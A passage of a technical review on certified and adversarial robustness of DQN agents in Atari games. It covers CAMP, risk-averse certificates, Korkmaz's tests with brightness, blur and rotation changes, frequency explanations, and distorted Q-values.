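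At ε = 0.005 per frame, the total l2 budget for the episode is 0.005 × √2,500 = 0.25. A single frame of the perturbations on which SA-DQN trained has an l2 norm of 0.33, so the certificate doesn't cover even one such frame.

The RoadRunner figure of 18,001 at ε = 0.005 also depends on very rare games. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives a p′ of about three in ten million, and 1,000 sampled games are too few to measure outcomes that rare. The figure is therefore more an estimate from the worst sampled games than a proof.

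### CAMP and the certified return

Most smoothed DQNs simply train on noisy images, which doesn't directly maximise what the certificate can prove. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train for the certificate itself. Since a smoothing radius grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, their loss includes a penalty when this gap is small:

λ · max{ 0, η − [ Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂) ] }

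Here η is the desired gap and λ is the weight of the penalty. Adding this penalty to the usual DQN loss inflated the Q-values, a problem that Oikarinen and colleagues had also observed in SA-DQN. CAMP therefore uses two networks. A reference network learns from rewards as usual, and a primary network imitates its choices while widening the gap. CAMP also uses the reference network to check whether the leading action is better, which makes training less likely to widen the gap in favor of a worse action.

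For certification, Wang and colleagues play 10,000 noisy games and apply the method of Kumar, Levine and Feizi. If a share P of these games reaches a given score, then under an adversary with a total l2 budget τ for the episode the share is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ )

Suppose 90 per cent of games reach the score without an attack. At least 61 per cent still do when the adversary's budget is τ = σ, and at least 24 per cent when it is 2σ. Combining these bounds across all scores gives a lower bound on the expected return. Unlike an action certificate, this guarantee does not end at a fixed radius, but it weakens quickly as the budget grows. At σ = 0.1, an adversary who can change every pixel of one frame by one grey level has a budget of 3.3σ, at which only 2 per cent of games are guaranteed to reach the score.

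CAMP's largest gain was in a version of cart-pole where the agent sees the last five observations. At σ = 0.4 and budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, its certified return was double that of an agent trained on noisy observations. CAMP also did much better in a simple driving task. The gains on Atari were smaller. They were clearest at episode budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 in a one-point version of Pong, 0.15 to 0.40 in Freeway and 0 to 0.30 in BankHeist. Changing every pixel in one frame by one grey level takes a budget of 0.33, which only the top of the Freeway range exceeds. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in Pong and Freeway.

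CAMP widens the gaps, but the smallest ones remain very small. Across 10,000 games of cart-pole, the smallest gap was 0 for agents trained only on noise and usually below 0.0001 for CAMP. An adversary who waits for the right moment could still change the action with a very small perturbation, so the higher certified returns must come from the rest of the game.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the agents with PGD and a stronger version that adjusts its step size. CAMP agents kept more of their score than noise-trained agents in most settings, especially in BankHeist. Scores under attack were higher than the certified returns, as expected, because the certificate allows for the worst adversary. The attacks began using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the moments when a wrong action does the most damage, so the results don't establish how an agent would perform against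 an attacker that timed its perturbations better.

### Certifying a cautious view of the reward

An agent can have a high expected return and still fail disastrously in rare games. Mu and colleagues compute the lowest average reward among all distributions of games that an adversary could produce within its budget. They do this by solving a convex optimisation problem, whose best solution a computer can find reliably. They report tighter l2 bounds than earlier methods and also cover changes limited by the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

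Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that built CAR-DQN, extended this framework in September 2026 to risk-averse evaluation. They replace the average of the total reward X with

(1/β) · log E[ exp(βX) ],  with β below 0

For β close to zero, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so uneven results lower the value when β is negative. Suppose one agent always scores 10 and another scores 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10, but at β = −0.1 the second agent's value is 5.7. The certificate gives a lower bound on this value under attack.

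Li and colleagues tested the method on standard control environments and on a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for average performance, particularly at large budgets. This held even when agents were evaluated on average performance. As training became more risk-averse, the bounds first rose and then fell, because the agents became too cautious.

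## Brightness, blur and rotation tests of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN

Brightening a screen or slightly tilting a camera changes what an agent observes and requires no knowledge of the agent's network. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on six such changes and concluded that agents with standard training are more robust to them. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) had already made this claim, but only about SA-DQN.

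If the 2023 paper's conclusion is right, certified training removes robustness that the agent would otherwise have had outside the ball. The paper's table of scores at fixed settings shows little difference between the three kinds of training. The conclusion depends instead on a set of curves showing the effect of each change as it grows stronger, and the paper omits several details needed to check them.

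### Six changes and their settings

Korkmaz looked for changes that greatly reduce an agent's score while the picture still looks much the same. She defines a high-sensitivity direction as a change that moves every observation by at most ε in perceptual distance, a measure of visible difference, and cuts the expected reward to less than a fraction δ of its usual value. An attack may use the network to compute such a change, whereas a natural change applies one fixed rule to every frame, regardless of which network is playing.

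The brightness and contrast rule treats each pixel s separately:

new s = α · s + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Median blur gives each pixel the median value of the k × k block around it. Compression artifacts are the blocks and ripples that appear in the picture when compression discards fine detail after a discrete cosine transform.

Three more changes move the picture. Rotation turns it about its centre, and a shift slides it by whole pixels. A perspective transform imitates a camera that views the screen at an angle. It fills the pixel at (i, j) with the old pixel at

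( (Γ₁₁i + Γ₁₂j + Γ₁₃) / (Γ₃₁i + Γ₃₂j + Γ₃₃), (Γ₂₁i + Γ₂₂j + Γ₂₃) / (Γ₃₁i + Γ₃₂j + Γ₃₃) )

where the numbers Γ follow from the new positions of the four corners. The size of the transform is the furthest distance that any corner moves.

| Game | Contrast α, brightness β | Blur block | Rotation | Shift in x and y | Perspective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1.2, 40 | 5 × 5 | 1.4° | 1, 1 | 1 |
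| JamesBond | 0.9, 20 | 3 × 3 | 1.6° | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Pong | 1.7, 40 | 3 × 3 | 3° | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Riverraid | 2.4, −275 | 5 × 5 | 1.8° | 1, 2 | 2 |
| TimePilot | 2.4, −260 | 5 × 5 | 5° | 2, 2 | 3 |

The paper does not give the strength of the compression artifacts. The other settings differ from game to game, apparently because Korkmaz picked values that damage the standard agent's performance in each game.

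### Damage and visibility

Scores in different games have different ranges, so Korkmaz reports the normalised impact:

impact = (clean score − score under the change) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the score fell to the lowest possible value. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a fall from 21 to 0 is an impact of 0.5. Each figure is an average over ten runs, which the 2021 version describes as ten episodes played by a trained agent. The standard errors therefore probably reflect chance variation between episodes rather than differences between training runs.

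For visibility, Korkmaz uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures:

distance = Σ over layers l of 1/(Hₗ Wₗ) · Σ over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ ( yₗ(s) − yₗ(ŝ) ) ‖²

The vector yₗ(s) contains the normalised activations of layer l at one position when the network's input is picture s. Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, and wₗ contains one fixed weight for each channel. Two identical pictures have a distance of 0. Korkmaz averages the distance over all frames of an episode.

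The next table gives each perturbation's impact on standard Double DQN agents and its perceptual distance. The first row is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the network to search for the closest image that changes the action.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.98 / 0.066 | 0.45 / 0.262 | 1.00 / 0.613 | 0.93 / 0.271 | 0.57 / 0.134 |
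| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 / 0.031 | 0.91 / 0.011 | 1.00 / 0.219 | 0.95 / 0.215 | 0.66 / 0.105 |
| Blur | 0.98 / 0.167 | 0.64 / 0.071 | 1.00 / 0.035 | 0.95 / 0.144 | 0.59 / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.052 | 0.64 / 0.028 | 0.99 / 0.102 | 0.94 / 0.042 | 0.58 / 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.99 / 0.049 | 0.87 / 0.065 | 1.00 / 0.246 | 0.94 / 0.095 | 0.62 / 0.117 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.88 / 0.133 | 0.96 / 0.251 | 0.80 / 0.225 | 0.58 / 0.159 |
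| Perspective | 1.00 / 0.040 | 0.87 / 0.012 | 1.00 / 0.014 | 0.97 / 0.042 | 0.62 / 0.044 |

The natural changes do at least as much damage as the attack in 24 of the 30 comparisons, and their perceptual distance is smaller in 27. The entry for rotation in TimePilot looks like a mistake. Its distance and standard error both match Pong's to four decimal places, and the raw score of 3,150 implies an impact of about 0.67, not 0.58. Correcting the impact would slightly strengthen Korkmaz's case.

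### The case against l-infinity robustness

Researchers usually study small l-infinity balls because people can't see changes of that size. Korkmaz argues that the l-infinity norm is a poor guide to what people would notice. Many natural changes alter individual pixels by far more than the ball allows, yet they are closer to the original picture in perceptual distance than the attack is.

These changes are also easy to make, whereas a Carlini–Wagner attack requires the network, real-time access to the agent's observations and a lot of computation. Because these simple changes do as much harm as an optimised attack, Korkmaz infers that harmful directions are common and can be found without a search.

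Korkmaz argues that certified training makes agents more robust to l-infinity perturbations but less robust to other changes. She attributes this loss to a shift in the image frequencies that the agents are sensitive to. On this view, much of the work on robust agents has been misdirected. She describes these agents as "misaligned with human perception" and calls for a new definition of robustness.

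The case against the l-infinity norm is strong in JamesBond, where a change of at most 20 grey levels, with a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of only 0.011, cuts the score by 91 per cent. In other games, the case depends on how well LPIPS suits Atari frames. LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so faint speckle on an empty background may count for more than a small object moving, even though a Pong player cares mostly about the ball. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that people can easily see a 3-degree rotation in Pong, the setting Korkmaz used, and a shift of one pixel along one axis and two along the other.

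Every agent in the table above had standard training, so the results show that natural changes are dangerous but not that certified training makes them more dangerous.

### The settings as ball radii

Changes in brightness and contrast can move an image far outside the certified ball. They change a pixel of value s by (α − 1)s + β. At the BankHeist setting, a pixel of value 100 becomes 160, a change of 60 grey levels, which is sixty times the training radius of 1/255. The table shows the same calculation for three grey values in each game, on a scale of 0 to 255 with values beyond either end cut off.

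| Game | 0 becomes | 100 becomes | 200 becomes | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 40 | 160 | 255 | 76 levels |
| JamesBond | 20 | 110 | 200 | 20 levels |
| Pong | 40 | 210 | 255 | 128 levels |
| Riverraid | 0 | 0 | 205 | 114 levels |
| TimePilot | 0 | 0 | 220 | 108 levels |

The last column gives the radius of a ball large enough to contain the changed frame, whatever grey values the original frame has. This radius is 20 to 128 times the training radius. The largest PGD attacks in the previous sections allowed changes of up to about 13 grey levels per pixel. In Riverraid, every pixel with a grey value below about 115 turns black, which a person would easily notice.

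Korkmaz does not state the pixel scale, but these settings make sense only on a scale of roughly 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, adding 40 would turn every pixel white.

Changes that move the picture have no useful radius, so the distance moved in pixels is easier to interpret. Rotation moves a point by its distance from the centre times the angle in radians. In an 84 by 84 frame, a 3 degree rotation moves the middle of each side by 2.2 pixels and the corners by 3.1. In Pong, the paddles are near the left and right edges, so one appears to move up and the other down by about two pixels, while a ball in the centre stays where it is.

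If Korkmaz rotated or shifted the original 210 by 160 frame instead, shrinking the frame to the network's input size would also shrink the movement. A one-pixel shift would become about half a pixel horizontally and 0.4 of a pixel vertically. Korkmaz does not say at which stage she made the changes.

### Fixed settings: almost every agent collapses

Korkmaz compared the three kinds of training in BankHeist and Pong, using the settings above. The table gives the normalised impact.

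| Change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Standard | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
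| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Certified training gives almost no protection against five of the six changes at these strengths, even though the comparison favored the robust agents. Korkmaz kept the settings that damage the standard agent and did not adjust them to harm SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN.

The same choice prevents the table from showing that standard training is better. In every row, the standard agent loses at least 96 per cent of the score it could lose, so the robust agents could hardly do worse. The standard agent's largest advantage in impact is 0.038, for compression artifacts in Pong. This corresponds to a final score of −19.4 instead of −21, and the standard error on the standard agent's impact is 0.032.

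Counting rows doesn't give a clear winner either. SA-DQN has a lower impact than the standard agent in five of the twelve comparisons, a higher impact in four and the same impact in three. RADIAL-DQN's impact is lower in three, higher in seven and the same in two. Most of these differences are 0.01 or less.

### The blur exception

Blur in BankHeist is the only test in the table where the agents differ greatly. With a 5 × 5 median blur, SA-DQN loses 0.3 per cent of its score, while the other two agents lose more than 98 per cent.

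SA-DQN loses its entire score when the BankHeist picture rotates or shifts, so its actions depend on the screen. The blur must therefore preserve the information it uses.

RADIAL-DQN does not share this advantage, although it normally trains at the same radius of 1/255. Training inside the ball therefore doesn't make every agent robust to blur in BankHeist. The evidence for SA-DQN comes from only one agent, so other SA-DQN agents might not be robust to blur either.

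In Pong, both robust agents do slightly better than the standard one under a 3 × 3 blur, but all three lose badly. The impacts correspond to scores of about −13 for SA-DQN, −17 for RADIAL-DQN and −21 for standard training.

Part of the reason may be that a median filter can delete small objects. A 3 × 3 block has nine pixels, so a bright object must fill at least five of them to determine the median. A white 2 × 2 square on black fills at most four, so the filter removes it completely. The Pong ball is only a few pixels across, so blurring the original frame might leave part of it visible, while blurring the shrunken frame might erase it. The LPIPS perceptual distance for this blur is only 0.035, among the smallest in Pong, so if the blur did erase the ball, losing the most important object on the screen barely affected LPIPS.

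### Brightness shifts from 3.1 to 20

The claim that standard agents are more robust rests on four curves, which plot impact against the strength of compression artifacts, brightness, rotation and contrast. Korkmaz reports that the standard agent did better across a wide range of strengths. In her brightness example, for β between 3.1 and 20, the impact was close to 1 on the adversarially trained agent and negligible on the standard agent.

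Varying the strength is a much better test than using fixed settings because it can reveal a range in which one agent still plays well and the other has failed, as in the brightness example. These shifts are also small enough to matter in practice, since few people would notice a screen becoming three grey levels brighter.

Neither the discussion of the curves nor their caption names the game or the training method. The 2021 paper plotted the same four changes for SA-DQN and a standard agent, so the robust agent in the 2023 curves is probably SA-DQN too. If so, the curves are not evidence about RADIAL-DQN. The text also gives no impact figures for intermediate strengths of rotation, contrast or compression artifacts.

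The shift β probably applies to pixels on a scale of 0 to 255, as in the table. A shift of 3.1 is then just over three times the training radius, and a shift of 20 is twenty times the radius. If pixels instead ranged from 0 to 1, even a shift of 3.1 would take every pixel far beyond white, and it's hard to see how the standard agent could have kept playing.

It makes little difference whether Korkmaz changed the brightness of the original frame or the shrunken one. Turning a colour frame grey takes a weighted average of the three colours, and shrinking it averages neighbouring pixels, so adding 3.1 to every value before averaging adds 3.1 to the result, except where a value reaches white.

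Korkmaz's 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, reprints these curves without new brightness or blur tests. It also reports that Gaussian noise had an impact of only 0.02 on SA-DQN in Pong and RoadRunner and 0.06 in BankHeist. Perturbations computed from a standard agent had much larger impacts of 1.0 in Pong, 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner. SA-DQN seems able to cope with some changes that weren't designed to harm it, though the paper doesn't give the size of the noise.

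### Does a collapse at 3.1 fit the PGD scores?

Brightening every pixel by 3.1 grey levels produces an image inside the ball of radius 5/255 and just outside the ball of radius 3/255. In the earlier experiments, SA-DQN with the convex relaxation kept nearly all of its score under PGD at 3/255 in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, and most of it at 5/255 in Freeway and BankHeist. It would therefore be surprising if its score in those games collapsed when the whole screen became slightly brighter.

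It would be possible, since PGD can miss harmful images. The brightness result would then mean that PGD had failed seriously as a test, because adding the same amount to every pixel is about the simplest perturbation.

The conflict could also disappear depending on the choice of game. SA-DQN loses more than half of its score in RoadRunner at 3/255 and nearly every point in Pong at 5/255. In Pong, its performance could in principle collapse just above 3/255.

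Another possibility is that Korkmaz used a different version of SA-DQN. She does not say whether her agents trained with PGD or with the convex relaxation, and the two versions perform very differently outside the ball. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports that the PGD version, under attack at 3/255, scored −19.4 in Pong, 36 in BankHeist and 0 in RoadRunner, far below the convex version in all three games. A collapse at 3.1 would be much less surprising for the PGD version.

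An earlier experiment gives some support for this. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find perturbations smaller than 1/255 that changed SA-DQN's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She concluded that the attack overcomes the certified defence. But no perturbation within the certified radius can change a certified action, so her Freeway agent must have lacked certificates that the convex version had in earlier experiments. It may have been the PGD version or a convex version that trained less successfully. If the 2023 curves come from a similar agent, they are evidence about adversarial training but not about agents with certified actions.

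Her standard agents also differ from those in the earlier papers. In BankHeist, their raw scores and impacts imply a clean score of roughly 850, compared with about 1,300 for the standard agents of Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues. The 2023 paper gives no clean scores for SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN, so readers can't tell how well its robust agents played on unaltered images.

A certificate at 1/255 on the original frame covers a uniform shift of one grey level. If the frame that is one level brighter also has a certificate, the action must stay the same at two levels, because the two balls overlap. An agent with certificates on the original frame and on the frames one, two and three levels brighter therefore keeps its original action under any uniform brightening of up to four levels. If SA-DQN did collapse at 3.1, it must lack at least one of these certificates on some frames.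 Anyone with a trained agent could check which ones are missing, which could help to settle the matter.

### A partial repeat in Pong and Freeway

Neither the 2023 paper nor Korkmaz's web page about it mentions released code, which would show the pixel scale and the version of SA-DQN used. The closest thing to an independent replication is an appendix by Sun and colleagues, a different group from the one that built S-DQN. They tested four of the natural changes on a standard DQN and SA-DQN, comparing these changes with their own attack. Their agents received one grey 84-by-84-pixel frame at a time, as in the original SA-DQN experiments.

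The table shows the scores of the standard DQN, followed by those of SA-DQN.

| Change | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 / 11 | 23 / 25 |
| Blur | −21 / −20 | 18 / 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 / −18 | 26.6 / 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 / −21 | 26 / 24 |

SA-DQN scores higher than the standard DQN in five of the eight cases, lower in two and the same in one. Its largest lead is under brightness and contrast changes in Pong, where it wins comfortably while the standard DQN loses every point. Korkmaz found that both agents collapsed under this change in Pong. Sun and colleagues don't list their brightness, contrast or blur settings, so the difference might be because they used a weaker change.

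Freeway also looks slightly different when measured by normalised impact. SA-DQN usually scores about 30 there without an attack, compared with 34 for the standard DQN. If that holds for these agents, the one-pixel shift lowers SA-DQN's score by 20 per cent and the standard DQN's by 24 per cent, so SA-DQN loses the smaller share despite its lower score. Rotation would then be the only one of the eight cases in which SA-DQN loses the larger share, at 30 per cent against 22.

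These results are too limited to show that SA-DQN is the more robust agent. Most of the scores have a standard deviation of 0, so each of these is effectively a single game repeated. Freeway scores between 21 and 25 are also hard to interpret, since an agent can apparently earn about 22 by pressing one button throughout. Sun and colleagues cite Korkmaz's changes as evidence that robust methods such as SA-DQN are brittle. A denoising defence scored higher than both agents in all eight cases.

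The repeat supports Korkmaz's conclusion about the failure of certified training, but gives little support to the conclusion that standard training is more robust. SA-DQN lost almost every point in Pong under a rotation of 1 degree, which moves the edge of an 84 by 84 frame by less than a pixel. The standard DQN did no better than SA-DQN under any change in Pong, and in Freeway it did better only when the picture moved.

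Korkmaz's 2021 paper also predicted that adversarially trained agents would have difficulties in ProcGen because they are more sensitive to natural perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues found little sign of this in their ProcGen experiments, though they used PPO agents rather than DQNs. However, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* reports that RADIAL training gave agents some resistance to changes in the environment itself but made them perform significantly worse when nothing had changed.

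## Why training inside the ball might help or hurt outside it

Training at 1/255 gives no certificate for a much brighter or blurred screen, but it changes the agent's weights and so could make its response to such a screen better or worse. Researchers have tried to explain the effect by studying the direction of a perturbation, its spatial frequency and the Q-values that robust training produces.

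### Brightness as a direction

In the two-pixel network of the first section, the gap between the Q-values is x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is 0.25 when both pixels are 0.5. Adding t to both pixels changes the gap to 0.25 + 0.5t, so the actions tie only at t = −0.5, when the screen is completely black. That change is three times the safe radius of 0.167, because the worst image in the ball darkens one pixel and brightens the other.

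Another network might have the gap x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. Its gap at (0.5, 0.5) is also 0.25, but here darkening both pixels is the worst an adversary can do. The actions tie when each pixel shifts by −0.125, which is at the edge of the safe ball.

For any linear gap of size g with weights wᵢ,

safe radius = g / Σ |wᵢ|

size of the uniform shift that ties the actions = g / | Σ wᵢ |

Positive and negative weights cancel in the second sum but not in the first. A network can therefore always withstand a uniform shift as large as its safe radius, and more cancellation lets it withstand a larger one. Training that enlarges the safe radius may reduce this cancellation, as a third network shows.

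| Gap | Safe radius | Uniform shift that ties the actions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.167 | −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If training turned the first network into the third, the safe radius would grow by half and the tolerance to darkening would fall by half. If it turned the second into the third, both would double.

An Atari frame has 7,056 pixels, so the effects of a uniform shift on different pixels can cancel far more. If the weights were independent, random and centred on zero, the uniform shift needed to tie the actions would typically be about √7,056 = 84 times the safe radius. A standard agent that fails under an attack of a quarter of a grey level could then still play on a screen 20 levels brighter.

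Robust training may remove some of this protection. In a linear network, an adversary with radius ε can lower the gap by ε Σ |wᵢ|, so penalizing the worst case in effect penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians use the same penalty to push most weights to zero, and when few nonzero weights remain, fewer terms can cancel each other.

Measurements in Korkmaz's 2021 study of vulnerabilities fit this idea. She turned each pixel black, one at a time, and recorded

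K(i, j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, the action chosen when pixel (i, j) is black)

which is zero unless the action changes. She then divided the sum of the absolute K values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If n pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, this ratio is √n, so its square gives an effective number of sensitive pixels.

| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
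| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

SA-DQN's sensitivity is concentrated on far fewer pixels in every game. But the ratio ignores the size of the losses, so SA-DQN could be less sensitive at every pixel and still have the lower ratio. Blackening a pixel also doesn't measure its weight.

Korkmaz also mapped the sensitive pixels. In Freeway, the standard agent's sensitive pixels were in the part of the screen where it plays, while SA-DQN's formed a regular grid. She suggests that robust training separates an agent's sensitivity from the features that matter for play. RoadRunner fits this hypothesis poorly, because the standard agent's sensitive pixels there were in an area it can never visit.

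### Directions shared with standard agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) tested whether one perturbation direction can harm an agent throughout a game. She took a random frame from a standard agent's game and computed a small perturbation that changed the agent's action in that frame. She then scaled the perturbation to a fixed Euclidean length and added it to every frame of another game. She chose the length so that random noise of the same length did little damage.

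A fixed perturbation can do more harm than one computed separately for each frame. In JamesBond, with one of the two attack methods, the fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.61 on the standard agent, compared with 0.10 for the separate ones. It kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Like the fixed perturbation, a brightness shift is nearly the same on every frame.

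Perturbations from a standard agent playing the same game also harm SA-DQN. Perturbations from a standard agent playing a different game, CrazyClimber, still had an impact of 0.66 on SA-DQN in Pong and 0.55 in RoadRunner, while random noise of equal length did almost no damage. Since only the direction changed, this is causal evidence that direction matters. It doesn't contradict any certificate at 1/255, because the limit on the perturbations was on their Euclidean length.

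The experiment doesn't show that robust training made these directions more dangerous. In RoadRunner, directions from a standard agent had an impact of 0.40 on SA-DQN, compared with 0.65 or 0.96 on standard agents, depending on the attack method. SA-DQN seems to have kept a milder form of the weakness in that game. In Pong, both kinds of agent lost all of their performance.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came to a different conclusion about where robust agents are sensitive. At each frame, she computed the gradient of a loss that grows as the preferred action becomes less likely. She then found the single direction z, of length 1, that best matches these gradients over many frames:

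z = the direction with the highest average of ( z · gradient )²

For SA-DQN, this principal direction was concentrated in small areas of the screen, away from the areas that mattered for the standard agent. Korkmaz calls the two patterns disjoint, but she reported in her 2022 paper that robust and standard agents share the same sensitive directions. Both findings could be true. The principal direction is only the strongest one, and a weaker shared direction could still ruin a game if it affects every frame.

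In RoadRunner and Freeway, SA-DQN's gradients also varied more from frame to frame. Korkmaz plotted standardised gradients, which show how unevenly sensitivity is spread over time but not which agent is more sensitive overall. Uneven sensitivity could matter outside the ball if the agent is most sensitive in frames where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

The 2024 study also measured whether natural changes to the game alter the sensitive directions. The score is 1 if the principal direction from the altered game captures as much of the original sensitivity as the original direction does, and 0 if it captures none. In BankHeist, a second unaltered game scored 0.84, a game with changed brightness and contrast 0.31, and a blurred game 0.10. In Pong, the same three scores were 0.49, 0.17 and 0.08. Training that makes the Q-values less sensitive around ordinary frames may therefore reduce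 sensitivity in the wrong directions for blurred frames. Korkmaz gives no separate scores for SA-DQN, so the study doesn't establish whether this mismatch explains any failure of robust training.

### Spatial frequency

Korkmaz's own explanation for the weakness of robust agents is spatial frequency, which describes how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. A uniform grey screen has only frequency zero, while a fine checkerboard has the highest frequency possible. A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, where F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other. Korkmaz measured the energy at frequency f as

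E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all u and v whose maximum is f

A perturbation that brightens every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level has an energy of 1, all of it at f = 0. One that brightens and darkens alternate pixels by one level, in a checkerboard pattern, has the same energy, all of it at f = 42.

Korkmaz found that Carlini–Wagner perturbations in Riverraid add high-frequency energy. Compression artifacts reduce high-frequency energy, while changes in brightness, contrast and perspective reduce low-frequency energy. She argues that training against high-frequency perturbations makes agents more vulnerable to changes in other frequency bands.

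Korkmaz's 2021 study of vulnerabilities provides the most direct evidence. She computed the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The perturbations for SA-DQN had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the standard agent, and she concludes that SA-DQN may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

To show that robust training trades low-frequency robustness for high-frequency robustness, an experiment would have to find that the robust agent fails at smaller low-frequency perturbations than a standard agent does. Finding that the smallest harmful perturbation has moved from high to low frequency isn't enough. Suppose a standard agent fails at a high-frequency perturbation of 0.3 grey levels or a low-frequency one of 5, and robust training raises these limits to 8 and 6. The smallest harmful perturbation is now low-frequency,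 but the robust agent can withstand larger perturbations of both kinds.

Another difficulty with the frequency argument is that the perturbation ball doesn't favour high frequencies. The uniform shift and the checkerboard are both in the ball of radius 1/255, so a bound over the ball covers both. The argument is more plausible for agents trained with PGD, because they learn to resist only the images that PGD's search finds.

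SA-DQN coped with blur in BankHeist, as would be expected if it had learned to ignore the fine, high-frequency detail that blur removes. But the same blur ruined the score of RADIAL-DQN, which normally trains on the same ball. Compression also removes high-frequency detail, and both robust agents failed under it. The frequency band of a change therefore doesn't predict on its own which agent will fail.

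In the 2024 diagnostic study, Korkmaz found that the frequencies in SA-DQN's principal direction were spread more evenly than those in the standard agent's, rather than concentrated at low frequencies. All this evidence is correlational, since none of these studies involved training DQNs against one frequency band at a time and testing them on the others.

### What happened with image classifiers

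Research on image classifiers also supports the frequency explanation. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on random noise or adversarial images made classifiers more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies but less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast. Korkmaz proposes the same trade-off for game-playing agents.

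*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) showed that adversarial training improves average accuracy on corrupted images if the radius is well chosen. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because the average can rise even if accuracy falls for a few kinds of corruption. The finding also suggests that a radius chosen to resist attacks may be wrong for ordinary image changes.

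Similarly, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) found in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing Under Common Corruptions* that classifiers certified by randomized smoothing are vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions such as weather changes.

These results make a trade-off in DQNs plausible, but they can't determine its size. A classifier trains on a fixed set of labelled photographs and makes one decision per image, whereas an Atari agent learns from a few simple, repetitive screens, and a wrong action changes the frames it sees next.

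### Distorted Q-values

Robust training can also change how an agent values its actions. As the RADIAL section explained, SA-DQN's fixed margin can push the preferred action's Q-value too high. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the penalty and the squared error balance when that Q-value is 0.005 above its training target. The target includes the next state's Q-value, which is also too high, so the errors accumulate. If the penalty is active in every state and γ = 0.99, they add up to 0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5.

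*Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested whether trained agents correctly rank the actions below their top choice. The agents had to take their second-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of states, which should lower their score only slightly if the ranking is good. SA-DQN lost more of its score than the standard agent. In BankHeist, the standard agent's loss never exceeded 0.55 of its possible loss, even when it took its second-ranked action in a large share of states.

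*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) repeated the test with the lowest-ranked action. The table gives the loss for the second-ranked action and then for the lowest-ranked one, each averaged over all shares of states from 0 to 1.

| Game | Robust agent | Standard DQN |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 / 0.311 | 0.191 / 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 / 0.345 | 0.247 / 0.393 |
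| Freeway | 0.351 / 0.241 | 0.302 / 0.311 |

In all three games, the robust agent lost more by taking its second-ranked action than its last-ranked one. The standard agent ranked these two actions in the correct order, though the difference in Freeway was small. Korkmaz doesn't name the robust agent's training method in the table, but the paper's curves show similar differences for SA-DQN and for CAR-DQN, which the paper calls Optimal Robust Policy.

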